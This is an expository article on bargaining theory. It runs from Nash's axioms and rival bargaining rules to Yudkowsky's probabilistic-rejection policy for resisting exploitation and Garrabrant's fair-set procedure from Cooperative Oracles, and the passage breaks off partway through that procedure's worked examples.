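# Defining a fair bargaining outcome from a single agent's point of view

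## The bargaining problem and the rules proposed for it

In game theory, a bargaining problem is a situation in which two agents can both gain by cooperating but prefer different ways of doing so. For example, a buyer and a seller may both profit from a sale at any price between $100 and $200, but the seller wants a higher price and the buyer a lower one. The mathematician John Nash gave the problem its standard form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), and economists have since proposed many rules that each pick one outcome for every such problem.

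Those rules choose an outcome for the pair of agents, while a smaller body of work starts from one agent's point of view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began it with *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), and Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues announced a formal version in *Cooperative Oracles* (2017). In their approach, each agent states what it would accept as fair, and a mechanism turns these statements into an outcome. The hard part is deciding what an agent should state, and the classical rules are the obvious place to look for an answer.

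### Why utilities have no common scale

Nash's theory describes each agent by its utility, a number for each outcome that records how much the agent wants it. The numbers come from the agent's choices between gambles. Suppose Alice prefers a trip to Rome to one to Oslo, and Oslo to staying at home. If she finds Oslo exactly as good as a coin toss between Rome and home, the utility of Oslo lies halfway between the other two. If she finds it exactly as good as a 70% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of home, its utility lies 70% of the way from home to Rome. Her choices determine only these proportions. In the coin-toss case, utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for Rome, Oslo and home describe her correctly, and so do 130, 80 and 30. In general, if a function u describes an agent's choices, so does any positive affine transformation of it, meaning au + b for any positive a and any b.

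The freedom to rescale utilities is harmless for a single agent but causes trouble with two. In an example of Nash's, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities in Nash's table, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Nash warned that the utility functions are arbitrary, so these figures don't show that Bill got the better deal. If all of Jack's numbers were multiplied by three, he would gain 15 but still make every choice exactly as before. "Split the gain equally" therefore has no fixed meaning without specifying how many units of Jack's utility count for one of Bill's, and neither man's choices determine that exchange rate. Yudkowsky granted this point, but took a fair division as given and asked what an agent should do with it.

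Utilities have a common scale if the agents can pay each other in a currency that all of them value alike, an assumption that economists call transferable utility. Nash showed that in this case each bargainer ends up with the same money profit. But people often don't value money alike. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* (2019), the economist Barry Nalebuff describes negotiating over a $5 million saving with a partner 2,000 times as large as his company. The partner argued that the money would change the lives of Nalebuff's side and hardly matter to the partner, so the partner should get 80% of the dollars to make the gains in utility roughly equal. Nalebuff's side answered that if money mattered so little to the partner, it could easily give up 80%, which would make the sacrifices roughly equal. The two arguments rest on the same facts, but the partner would get $4 million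 under the first and $1 million under the second. Laboratory evidence doesn't settle the matter, since of two experiments from the 1970s that Nalebuff cites, one came out closer to equal sacrifice and the other closer to equal gain.

### From a situation to a set of payoffs

A bargaining problem consists of a set S and a point d. S contains every pair of payoffs, in utility, that the two agents can reach together. The disagreement point d gives the payoffs they get if they reach no agreement. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) lists the usual conditions that S is convex and bounded and that at least one outcome in it is better than d for both agents. S is convex because agents can agree to lotteries. For example, a couple who can agree on the park or on the cinema can also agree to toss a coin, which gives each of them the average of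 their two payoffs. The Pareto frontier consists of the outcomes at which neither agent can gain without the other losing. Either agent can bring about d alone by refusing to agree, while any other outcome requires the consent of both, so neither has a reason to accept less than it gets at d.

Sometimes the disagreement point is obvious. If a country's talks on joining the European Union fail, for example, the old tariffs stay. In other cases the theorist has to choose it, and a common choice is each agent's maximin value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. The lecture notes *Bargaining* work through a game in which a row player and a column player each have two moves, with possible payoffs of (0, 2), (5, 2), (3, 4) and (1, 0). The row player can guarantee itself an average of 15/7, about 2.1, by playing its moves with probabilities 2/7 and 5/7. The column player can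 guarantee itself 2. Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point, then gives about (3.6, 3.4). If the disagreement point were (1, 0) instead, the same rule would give (4, 3), so an agent that can change the disagreement point can change the deal.

Two situations with the same S and d count as the same problem, even if they differ in other respects. Economists call this assumption welfarism. Chen and Maskin (1999), in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, point out that it rules out perhaps the most common solution, cutting a single good in half. In their example, the attainable payoffs are all the pairs of utilities that add up to at most 1. That set is symmetric, so a rule that treats the agents alike and wastes nothing must give each a utility of 1/2, but half of the good is worth 2/3 to one agent and 1/3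 to the other.

In a two-agent example, Alice and Bob have disagreement point (0, 0). With Alice's payoff written first, the attainable set is the four-sided figure with corners (0, 0), (0, 8), (4, 8) and (20, 0). Along the top edge, Alice's payoff can rise from 0 to 4 while Bob's stays at 8. The Pareto frontier is the sloping edge from (4, 8) to (20, 0), where Bob loses 1 unit for every 2 that Alice gains. If Alice gets x on that edge, Bob gets 10 − x/2.

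### Four rules and their axioms

A bargaining rule is a function that picks one outcome for every bargaining problem. Theorists usually defend a rule by listing axioms, which are properties that each seem reasonable on their own, and proving that only this rule satisfies all of them.

The Nash rule picks the outcome with the largest product of gains, (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂). For Alice and Bob the product is x(10 − x/2), which peaks at x = 10, so the rule gives (10, 5). A product is an odd thing to care about for its own sake. The case for it is Nash's theorem that no other rule satisfies these four axioms together:

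- Pareto optimality: the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two agents leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: a positive affine transformation of either agent's utility changes the numbers in the outcome accordingly, and leaves the actual agreement as it was.
- Contraction independence: if some outcomes disappear and the chosen one remains available, the rule still chooses it. Most of the literature calls this axiom "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

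We can follow the proof on the example. Scale invariance lets us divide Alice's utilities by 10 and Bob's by 5. The point (10, 5) becomes (1, 1), and the sloping edge becomes part of the line on which the two payoffs add up to 2. We then enlarge the set to the whole triangle under that line. Because the triangle is symmetric, symmetry and Pareto optimality force the choice of (1, 1). When we remove the extra outcomes, contraction independence keeps the choice at (1, 1), which is (10, 5) in the original units.

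The enlargement is the step that has drawn objections. In the old units, the triangle contains the outcome (0, 10), although Bob can never get more than 8. Thomson (2022) notes in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* that Nash expressed misgivings about contraction independence in 1953, and that Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that removing certain outcomes favours one agent over the other and seems to call for a different choice. For instance, if every outcome worth more than 12 to Alice is removed, the most she can get falls by 40% while the most Bob can get stays the same, but the Nash rule still gives (10, 5).

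Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that does respond to such losses. It uses each agent's aspiration payoff a, the most that the agent could get while the other still does no worse than at d. Here the aspirations are 20 for Alice and 8 for Bob. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks the frontier point at which both agents achieve the same fraction of their greatest possible gain:

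(x₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂)

Alice and Bob each get 5/9 of their aspiration, which gives about (11.1, 4.4). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule keeps Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, but replaces contraction independence with individual monotonicity: an agent must not lose when the set of attainable outcomes grows and the other agent's aspiration stays the same. The Nash rule violates this condition. Suppose Alice and Bob discover a new way of working together that gives them (20, 4.5). Every old outcome remains attainable and neither aspiration changes, but the Nash rule now selects the new outcome, and Bob drops from 5 to 4.5. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule he rises from 4.4 to 5.7.

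The egalitarian rule equates the gains themselves, picking the best outcome at which x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂, here about (6.7, 6.7). Kalai proved in 1977 that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. The first two are symmetry and a weak form of Pareto optimality, which requires that no other attainable outcome be better for both agents. The third, translation invariance, means that adding a constant to an agent's utilities shifts that agent's payoff by the same constant, but it doesn't cover multiplying them. The fourth, strong monotonicity, means that no agent ever loses when the attainable set grows. This guarantee is attractive, but the rule gives up scale invariance to provide it.

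The utilitarian rule maximises the sum x₁ + x₂. Each unit taken from Bob yields two for Alice, so the rule gives (20, 0), and Bob gets no more than he would without a deal. As Kıbrıs observes, the rule ignores the disagreement point, and in some problems it leaves an agent worse off than disagreement would, unless the theorist explicitly excludes such outcomes. It satisfies Pareto optimality and contraction independence and treats the agents alike, but it lacks scale invariance, and several outcomes can tie for the largest sum.

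The table gives the outcomes for Alice and Bob in the original problem and after three changes. In the column where Bob's utilities triple, the results are converted back into the old units, so they differ from the original only if the agents act differently.

| Rule | Original problem | Bob's utilities tripled | No outcome above 12 for Alice | New outcome (20, 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (10, 5) | (10, 5) | (10, 5) | (20, 4.5) |
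| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (11.1, 4.4) | (11.1, 4.4) | (8.6, 5.7) | (14.3, 5.7) |
| Egalitarian | (6.7, 6.7) | (12, 4) | (6.7, 6.7) | (7.3, 7.3) |
| Utilitarian | (20, 0) | (4, 8) | (12, 4) | (20, 4.5) |

Tripling Bob's utilities adds no information about Bob, but it moves the utilitarian outcome from Alice's favourite point on the frontier to Bob's. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, therefore distinguishes the egalitarian and utilitarian rules, which make sense only if the utilities are already on a common scale, from the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, which need no such scale. He credits John Harsanyi with the observation that some rescaling always makes the egalitarian, utilitarian and Nash outcomes coincide. For Alice and Bob, doubling Bob's utilities does this. Equal gains then fall at (10, 10), which is the Nash outcome in the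 new units, and no other outcome has a larger sum. One can read the Nash rule as choosing the exchange rate between utilities at which equality and total welfare stop conflicting, though this doesn't settle whether that rate is fair.

The outcome of a scale-invariant rule can still depend on the agents' attitudes to risk, because their utilities reflect those attitudes. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants high. If both are risk-neutral, the Nash rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If only the candidate is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the Nash rule sets it at 1/3 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule at 0.38. The candidate gets less under both rules because it is risk-averse. It would do better to hide this, so whoever applies the rule has to worry about whether the reported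 utilities are true.

### When nobody imposes a rule

All four rules use the whole problem to determine every agent's payoff at once. Kıbrıs says such a function can be understood either as a prediction of what negotiators will do or as a recommendation of the kind an arbitrator would make. More recently, *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) interprets a family of rules that includes Nash's as the decisions of an arbitrator who consults several inequality-averse experts about each outcome and adopts the most favourable evaluation.

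Often there is no arbitrator. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, notes that cooperative game theory recommends payoffs without explaining how to impose them, and quotes Nash's admission in 1953 that the parties need "a sort of umpire" to hold them to their commitments. Without one, Alice can argue for the utilitarian rule and Bob for the egalitarian, each citing a respectable principle for the rule that gives them the most. Even a shared commitment to equality would not settle the outcome, because equal gains give (6.7, 6.7), while equal sacrifices, measured from the aspirations of 20 and 8, give about (14.7, 2.7). Asking which rule a society would settle on doesn't help much either. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, looks for the outcomes that are easiest to sustain as a social norm, and gets the Nash rule, the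 Kalai–Smorodinsky rule or an equal split of money depending on assumptions about technology.

Two small games show what an agent faces when it has to decide for itself. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of a fixed sum and a responder accepts or rejects it, with both getting nothing if the responder rejects. A responder who cares only about the money currently on offer should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knows this will offer almost nothing. As a bargaining problem, the game is symmetric, so the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all recommend an equal split. But the responder can pursue that split only by accepting or rejecting what it is offered. It needs to know in advance which offers to refuse, and each refusal costs it money.

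In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In Yudkowsky's version, both get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two players who reason separately end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. If they can bind themselves to an agreement, they have a bargaining problem with disagreement point (2, 2), and all four rules give (3, 3). Agreement is easy here because the payoffs are symmetric, unlike those in Alice and Bob's problem.

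An agent in this position needs a fairness criterion, which specifies the outcomes it accepts as fair to itself. Garrabrant and colleagues use a formal version, the "fair set" of outcomes in which an agent does not feel exploited. They claimed to have reduced the division of gains from a group task to an individual one, and added that how to define what is fair to oneself was "still wide open". Before she meets Bob, Alice has to decide whether to hold out for 6.7, 10, 11.1 or 20, and what she will do if his answer is incompatible with hers.

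## Accepting an unfair deal without rewarding unfairness

If two agents each refuse every deal that falls short of their own fairness criterion, and the criteria differ even slightly, they will never reach a deal. If an agent instead accepts whatever its opponent considers fair, opponents gain by claiming that they deserve more. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky proposed a policy between these extremes, in which the agent accepts some deals that it considers unfair, provided that the opponent also ends up with less than the fair deal would have given it.

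### Deals that cost both sides something

Yudkowsky's example is a four-round version of his prisoner's dilemma, played by Carol and Dave. If both defect in every round, their payoffs are (8, 8), with Carol's listed first. If both cooperate in every round, they get (12, 12). No court enforces their promises, but like two programs that can read each other's source code, each can tell in advance which deals the other will accept.

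Suppose Carol learns from Dave's code that he will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that she cooperates in all four. The result would be (9, 14). This is better for her than 8, and it lies on the Pareto frontier, but Yudkowsky thinks it obvious that she should refuse. If Dave can predict that she would accept 9, neither he nor anyone else who reads her code has a reason to offer her 12. But if he can predict that she would refuse, he knows that holding out for 14 would get him only 8.

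To turn this into a general rule, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at a workshop assumed a "magical" definition N of the fair outcome, which here is (12, 12). They then wrote down a definition of unexploitability with two conditions:

- A rational agent does worse than N only if its opponent also does worse than N.
- If bargaining fails, the agent does worse than the Nash equilibrium only if its opponent does too.

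A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In this game it is mutual defection, which is also the disagreement point (8, 8). Yudkowsky notes that the definition forbids giving in to blackmail, which would leave the victim worse off and the blackmailer better off than if they had never interacted. Both conditions compare a player's payoff only with that same player's payoff in another outcome, so the definition doesn't need a common scale for Carol's and Dave's utilities, although someone still has to supply N.

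The definition excludes (9, 14), where Carol gets less than 12 and Dave gets more, but it permits many deals inside the frontier. Suppose Dave sincerely believes that (12, 12) favours Carol and that (11, 13) would be fair. (Yudkowsky's figure is just outside the attainable set, since the frontier gives Dave 12⅔ when Carol gets 11, but this doesn't affect the argument.) If Carol agreed to (11, 13), other agents would have a reason to adopt Dave's idea of fairness. But she can safely accept (10, 11), because Dave gets less than the 12 he would have got by agreeing with her. Dave can accept it too, because Carol gets less than the 11 he considers fair for her. Both think the deal is unfair, but it gives each of them more than 8.

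In a clarification to the post, Yudkowsky explains how two agents might arrive at such a deal. Each lists its own fair outcome, followed by deals that are increasingly unfair to itself and increasingly bad for the opponent. His example is (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), in which the agent gives up two units for every unit it takes from the opponent. In the same proportions, Carol's list would be (12, 12), (11, 11.5), (10, 11), and Dave's would be (11, 13), (10.5, 12), (10, 11). The lists meet at (10, 11). If the deals become too skewed before the lists meet, the agents should stop listing deals well short of the disagreement point and fall back on that point as a last resort.

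Dave can't gain by exaggerating. If he claimed that (10, 13⅓) was fair, the lists would meet at about (8.4, 10.2), lowering his payoff by 0.8 and Carol's by 1.6. Yudkowsky accepts Carol's larger loss. He requires each step down the list to reduce the opponent's payoff, even if it reduces the agent's own payoff by more. Carol must not make her list more lenient for opponents who claim more, since that would make exaggeration profitable again. She also loses, on average, by lowering her standard when some of the agents she meets are looking for someone to exploit. Yudkowsky infers that everyone has an incentive to be fair by a shared standard, which he calls the "Galactic Schelling Point".

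### Accepting with a probability

In many negotiations, there is no list of slightly worse deals to choose from. In the ultimatum game, for example, the responder can only accept or reject the offer. It can still reduce the proposer's expected gain by rejecting some unfair offers at random, as Yudkowsky suggests in *Ultimatum game*, a 2016 entry for the online encyclopedia Arbital.

Let the sum be 1 and the responder's fair share f, and suppose the proposer offers x, which is less than f. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 1 − x. A fair offer would have left it with 1 − f. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer can expect p(1 − x), which is less than the fair amount whenever

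p < (1 − f)/(1 − x)

The responder accepts with a probability just under (1 − f)/(1 − x), where f is the share it considers fair and x is the share it is offered. For a 60/40 offer and a 50/50 standard, this is just under 0.5/0.6, or 5/6. With $10 to divide, a proposer who offers $4 keeps $6 slightly less than five times in six, so it expects slightly less than $5. The responder expects about $3.33, whereas always refusing unfair offers would give it nothing. For lower offers, the responder should set its probability slightly further below the limit, so that the proposer's expected gain keeps falling as the offer gets worse.

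Random refusal still means sometimes turning down $4 and getting nothing. This is a mistake according to causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects, because refusing can't change an offer the proposer has already made. Yudkowsky instead uses logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses its policy knowing that others may already have predicted it. However, according to the entry, nobody has formally derived the random policy for two agents who both reason this way. If each did what it would have liked to commit to beforehand, both would try to commit first, and neither has an obvious way to be first.

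People in experiments reject low offers much more often than the formula requires. The table compares the formula's limits with acceptance rates from a study the entry cites.

| Offer out of $10 | Formula's limit on acceptance | Human acceptance rate | Proposer's expected payoff against humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83.3% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71.4% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62.5% | 27% | $2.16 |
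| $1 | 55.6% | 20% | $1.80 |

Yudkowsky suggests that responders may be giving the proposer roughly as much, in expectation, as the proposer tried to give them. He adds that harshness can make sense if some responders are soft. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 70%, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, but a few accept it with probability 90%, which gives $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is soft, offering $3 pays better than offering $5. In the data, people refuse low offers often enough to make them unprofitable, but this doesn't establish that they reason this way.

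Mikhail Samin extended the method to other conflicts in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024). The general limit on the probability of giving in is

(n − d)/(o − d)

where n is the opponent's payoff at the fair outcome, o is its payoff if the agent gives in, and d is its payoff if the agent refuses. Samin applies the method to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both go straight, each gets −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. Suppose they consider it fair to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth 2 to each. If one driver commits to going straight, the other should swerve with a probability just under 102/105, or about 97%. The committed driver then expects slightly less than 2 and would have done better to accept the coin toss. The small risk of a crash is a sufficient deterrent because a crash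 is so much worse than losing the toss.

The limit depends only on the opponent's payoffs. If the responding driver stood to lose 10,000 in a crash instead of 100, the formula would still have that driver risk it about 3% of the time, for an expected loss of roughly 300. Such a policy can be worth having if it prevents nearly all threats, but it leads to large expected losses against an opponent who threatens anyway.

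In Carol and Dave's game, Carol could use the same formula to accept the (9, 14) offer with probability just under 2/3 and get about 8.7 on average instead of 8. A commenter on the 2013 post proposed something close to this, with Carol accepting (11, 13) with probability 80%. Dave would then expect exactly 12, the same as if he had agreed with her. Samin points out that this leaves Dave indifferent between a fair deal and an unfair demand, so the probability has to be slightly below 80%.

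Other acceptance curves also make a fair offer the proposer's best choice. A commenter on Samin's post suggested accepting with a probability equal to the fraction on offer, which makes the proposer's expected payoff highest at an even split. Under that rule, a responder accepts $4 out of $10 only 40% of the time and $1 only 10% of the time, compared with nearly 83% and nearly 56% under Yudkowsky's rule. Both rules deter unfair offers, but Yudkowsky's wastes much less money when the other side has made an honest mistake.

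*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use the idea at work. Before a pay review, its author told his boss that the probability of his staying would be 100% if he got the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. The boss didn't see the roll, although the employee had offered a cryptographic way to prove it was honest. This happened in a risk analytics team, and one commenter warned that in most other workplaces the same announcement would permanently damage trust. A single case in which the employee stayed is weak evidence of whether the stated probabilities affected the rating.

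### Armstrong's variant without a penalty

Both of Yudkowsky's methods waste something even when neither side is trying to exploit the other. Some waste may be unavoidable, because according to the Arbital entry, Stuart Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining solution can both be on the Pareto frontier and remove every incentive to lie about one's utilities. In the comments on the 2013 post, Armstrong proposed a way to waste less. Each player names a fair outcome and receives the amount the other player considers fair for them. If Carol names (12, 12) and Dave names (11, 13), Carol gets 11 and Dave gets 12, which is better for both than (10, 11).

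Dave can't raise his own payoff by exaggerating, because his claim determines only what Carol gets. But this also means that he can reduce her payoff for free. If he names (10, 13⅓), she drops to 10 and he still gets 12. Armstrong's variant is the case of Yudkowsky's lists in which the penalty is zero. To see what the size of the penalty does, let both players' lists take p units from the opponent for every unit that the player gives up. In Yudkowsky's series p is 0.5. The lists then meet at these points:

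| Penalty p | Dave claims (11, 13) | Dave claims (10, 13⅓) | Cost to Dave of the larger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (11, 12) | (10, 12) | none |
| 0.1 | (10.9, 11.9) | (9.8, 11.8) | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | (10, 11) | (8.4, 10.2) | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | (8, 9) | no deal, (8, 8) | 1 |

One commenter objected to zero penalties because they leave Dave's behaviour undefined, since standard theory doesn't predict how an agent chooses between options it values equally. The commenter imagined "pirates", agents who maximise their own payoff but break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other side. Against Armstrong's rule, a pirate would name the outcome that gives Carol as little as possible. Even a tiny penalty stops this. It also guards against small errors in communication or in an agent's reasoning, which can change what an indifferent agent chooses.

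The commenter's other example was the "petty sadist", who places a small positive value on the other side's loss. The penalty for him can't be arbitrarily small. If Dave values each unit that Carol loses at 0.2 units of his own payoff, a penalty of 0.1 still leaves him a net gain from every unit he takes from her, so p has to exceed 0.2. Carol therefore needs some idea of how spiteful her opponents are to choose a penalty.

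If Carol expects no spite, she has reason to prefer a smaller penalty. Another commenter replaced the lists with continuous functions that give, for each payoff an agent might get, the most it will let its opponent have. As long as such a function is increasing, taking more from Dave can only lower Carol's own payoff at the point where the two functions meet. Each player therefore prefers a smaller penalty, and in the limit each gets what the other considers fair for them, minus a vanishing amount. The commenter who had raised the problem of pirates agreed that agents who can read each other's decision procedures perfectly would approach Armstrong's outcome. He called penalties the "training wheels" of cooperation between agents who disagree about fairness, with larger penalties needed when the agents trust each other less.

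A small penalty seems the better choice in this game. With a penalty of 0.1, each player loses only about 0.1 compared with Armstrong's variant, and Dave has a definite reason not to exaggerate. With a penalty of 0.75, an honest disagreement over a single unit leaves Carol no better off than she would be without a deal.

### Whether a penalty is blackmail

Some commenters thought that choosing Yudkowsky's penalties over Armstrong's variant was "pure blackmail", because Carol turns down an outcome that is better for both players in order to change what Dave will claim. One of them argued that if Dave had reliably committed to ignoring blackmail, Carol's penalty would hurt them both and achieve nothing, so the best penalty would be zero. Another commenter, who rejects most blackmail, made an exception for cases like this one, where the victim loses nothing by giving in and the blackmailer loses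 almost nothing by the blackmail. Armstrong's variant also allows blackmail. As he noted, its outcome is usually below the frontier, so the players can go on to negotiate improvements and blackmail each other while they do so.

A commenter on Samin's post proposed that an announced action is a threat only if carrying it out would leave the agent worse off than never having made the announcement. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments is protecting its own interests, so it isn't making a threat. A responder who rejects $4 gives up $4, so by this test its policy is a threat. The dispute continues, and the title of a July 2026 discussion that links to *Probabilistic Negotiation* is a question about whether rejecting unfair offers in the ultimatum game is a threat.

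Defenders can answer that the penalty is limited. The responder refuses only often enough to bring the proposer's expected payoff just below its fair payoff, and Yudkowsky stresses that the aim isn't to retaliate harder against worse offers. But this defence depends on what counts as the fair payoff. A proposer who sincerely believes that 60/40 is fair will see random refusals as an attempt to extract an extra $1 from it.

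The opponent can also copy the method. Samin argues that a responder should treat a $4 offer the same way even if the proposer has irrevocably committed to it, since otherwise proposers would have a reason to make such commitments. Yudkowsky's entry applies this to a machine that rejects everything below $9. If someone designed the machine, a proposer who considers $5 fair should offer it $9 with a probability of at most 55%. If the machine is instead a field that yields less grain than seems fair, the farmer should take the grain. But a commenter on Samin's post pointed out that both sides face the same decision. A target wants a policy of ignoring the threatener's commitments so that threateners gain nothing by threatening, and a threatener wants a policy of ignoring the target's refusals so that targets gain nothing by refusing. Something else has to break the symmetry. The commenter mentioned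 cooperation among targets, but thought that other considerations might favour the threateners.

### Opponents with other options

Yudkowsky warns in a further clarification that a penalty works only if it leaves the opponent worse off once its other opportunities are counted. Suppose a seller considers 10 cents a fair price for a paperclip that is worth 15 cents to the buyer. At that price the buyer would take 100 and gain $5. When the buyer insists on 8 cents, the seller agrees but supplies only 50, so the buyer gains $3.50. That is $1.50 less than at the fair price, but if the buyer can get the same deal from another seller, it gains $7 in total. Similarly, in the ultimatum game, a proposer who can collect $2 elsewhere after a refusal loses less by being refused. If the responder still considers $5 the proposer's fair payoff, it can accept the $4 offer with a probability of only just under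 3/4, instead of just under 5/6.

Letting the proposer try again after a refusal causes a similar problem. The proposer might open with $1, which the responder accepts slightly more than half the time, then move to $2 and $3 if refused. The responder never gets more than its fair share and often gets much less. One commenter on Samin's post suggested refusing every later offer that is still unfair, but a reply showed that this isn't enough. If the proposer offers $1 and then a fair $5, and the responder accepts the first offer half the time, the proposer gets $7 on average and the responder $3.

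The reply recommended always rejecting the first offer from such an opponent, explaining the policy, and applying the random rule only to an offer that is truly final. But an opponent may have an honest reason to make another offer, such as learning that its alternative is worse than it expected. The commenter saw no strategy that allows for this without being exploitable, since the responder often can't tell new information from a bargaining tactic.

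### The missing definition of N

The probability formula works for any value of f, so it protects an unreasonable standard as effectively as a reasonable one. A responder who thinks it deserves $9 out of $10 will accept an even split with probability just under 1/5. The proposer then expects less than $1 from offering $5 and exactly $1 from offering $9, so a proposer who cares only about money will offer $9. A proposer with its own standard can resist by offering $9 only some of the time, but then the two are again disagreeing about what is fair.

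The incentives encourage agents to share a standard of fairness, but don't determine which one. In Alice and Bob's problem from the previous section, suppose Alice proposes the Nash outcome (10, 5) and Bob proposes the egalitarian outcome (6.7, 6.7). Under Armstrong's variant, they get (6.7, 5). With even a small penalty, each would do better by adopting the other's standard, and once they shared a standard, neither would gain by claiming more. This would also be true if both considered (16, 2) fair.

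More recent work hasn't filled the gap. *Meta-agentic Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2025) lists cooperating with someone who has a different idea of fairness as a mostly unsolved problem. Two agents who differ only in what they want or have observed can coordinate by each asking what they would do in the other's place. This is harder if they differ in how they make decisions, because an agent may not know what it would mean to be itself with a different decision procedure. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, instead looks for ways to make conflict less harmful without requiring agents to agree on what is "fair".

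Defining N was the second problem Yudkowsky had written on the whiteboard. He hoped a good method for using N would reveal enough about its properties for people to work back to a definition.

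## How individual criteria combine into an outcome

Yudkowsky's two agents find a deal by writing separate lists and looking for an entry on both. Garrabrant and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for any number of players, each with its own standard of fairness, and proved that it always produces an outcome. The procedure takes the standards as given and puts very few limits on them.

### Fair sets

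*Cooperative Oracles* starts from a game in which each player has a finite number of actions and may choose among them at random. An outcome specifies the probability that each player takes each of its actions. Each player has a utility function over outcomes and a fair set, which contains the outcomes in which the player doesn't consider itself exploited. The utility functions must be continuous, so a small change in the probabilities can't cause a sudden jump in a player's utility.

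Garrabrant's examples use a new version of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Carol cooperates with probability p and Dave with probability q. Their utilities are:

- Carol: 2q − p
- Dave: 2p − q

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If both cooperate, the payoffs are (1, 1), with Carol's first, and if both defect, they are (0, 0). If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 2.

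Suppose Carol considers herself exploited whenever Dave gets more than she does. Her payoff minus Dave's is 3(q − p), so her fair set contains every outcome with p ≤ q. This includes the outcome where she defects and Dave cooperates, because she gets more than he does. Garrabrant admits his use of "fair" is a little odd, since agents may find it perfectly fair to exploit others.

A fair set has to correspond to a rule for how its owner responds. For each outcome, Carol's rule gives the probabilities of cooperating that she would find acceptable. The outcome belongs to her fair set exactly when her own probability in that outcome is one of them. For the fair set p ≤ q, the rule is "any probability up to Dave's". The rule must meet three conditions:

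- It always gives at least one acceptable response.
- If two responses are acceptable, so is every mixture of the two.
- It has a closed graph. If a series of outcomes approaches some limit, and acceptable responses to them approach a limit too, the limiting response is acceptable at the limiting outcome.

Mathematicians call a rule of this kind a Kakutani map. The first condition prevents a player from insisting on something that only the others can provide. For instance, Carol can't require a payoff of at least 1.1 in all circumstances, because if Dave always defects, she gets 0 at best and would have no acceptable response. But she can require that Dave never get more than she does, because she can always ensure this by defecting.

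The other two conditions rule out sudden jumps. Suppose Carol cooperates if Dave cooperates at least half the time, and otherwise defects. Dave does the reverse, cooperating only if Carol cooperates less than half the time. If Carol cooperates, Dave defects, but then Carol should defect too. If she defects, Dave cooperates, so she should cooperate. No outcome satisfies both of them. To turn her rule into a Kakutani map, Carol has to accept every probability of cooperating when Dave's is exactly one half. If Dave makes the same change, they can both cooperate half the time.

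### Why the fair sets always overlap

The procedure keeps the outcomes that belong to every player's fair set and picks a Pareto optimum among them. If there are several, it picks one arbitrarily. It isn't obvious that any outcome will remain, since the players may have written their fair sets without consulting each other. The proof that one does has four steps:

1. Combine the players' rules into a single rule for whole outcomes. To each outcome it assigns every combination of responses that the players find acceptable there. Since each player's rule is a Kakutani map, so is the combined rule.
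2. Apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The possible outcomes form a convex, closed and bounded set, and every Kakutani map from such a set to itself has a fixed point, which here means an outcome that is among those the rule assigns to it. Nash used the same theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.
3. In a fixed point, each player's own probabilities are acceptable to that player. The fixed points are therefore exactly the outcomes that belong to all the fair sets. They also form a closed and bounded set.
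4. A continuous function reaches a maximum on such a set. Among the mutually fair outcomes, take those that are best for player 1, then the best of these for player 2, and so on. Any outcome left at the end is a Pareto optimum, because nobody's payoff can rise without lowering the payoff of someone earlier in the order.

The last step only shows that a Pareto optimum exists. If the players used this step to choose an outcome, it would favour whoever came first.

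### Three examples

In Garrabrant's first example, both players object to getting less than the other. Carol's fair set is p ≤ q and Dave's is q ≤ p, so they overlap where p = q. Each player's payoff there equals their common probability of cooperating, so the only Pareto optimum is full cooperation, with payoffs of (1, 1). Each player's fair set contains outcomes in which that player exploits the other, but the other player's fair set excludes them.

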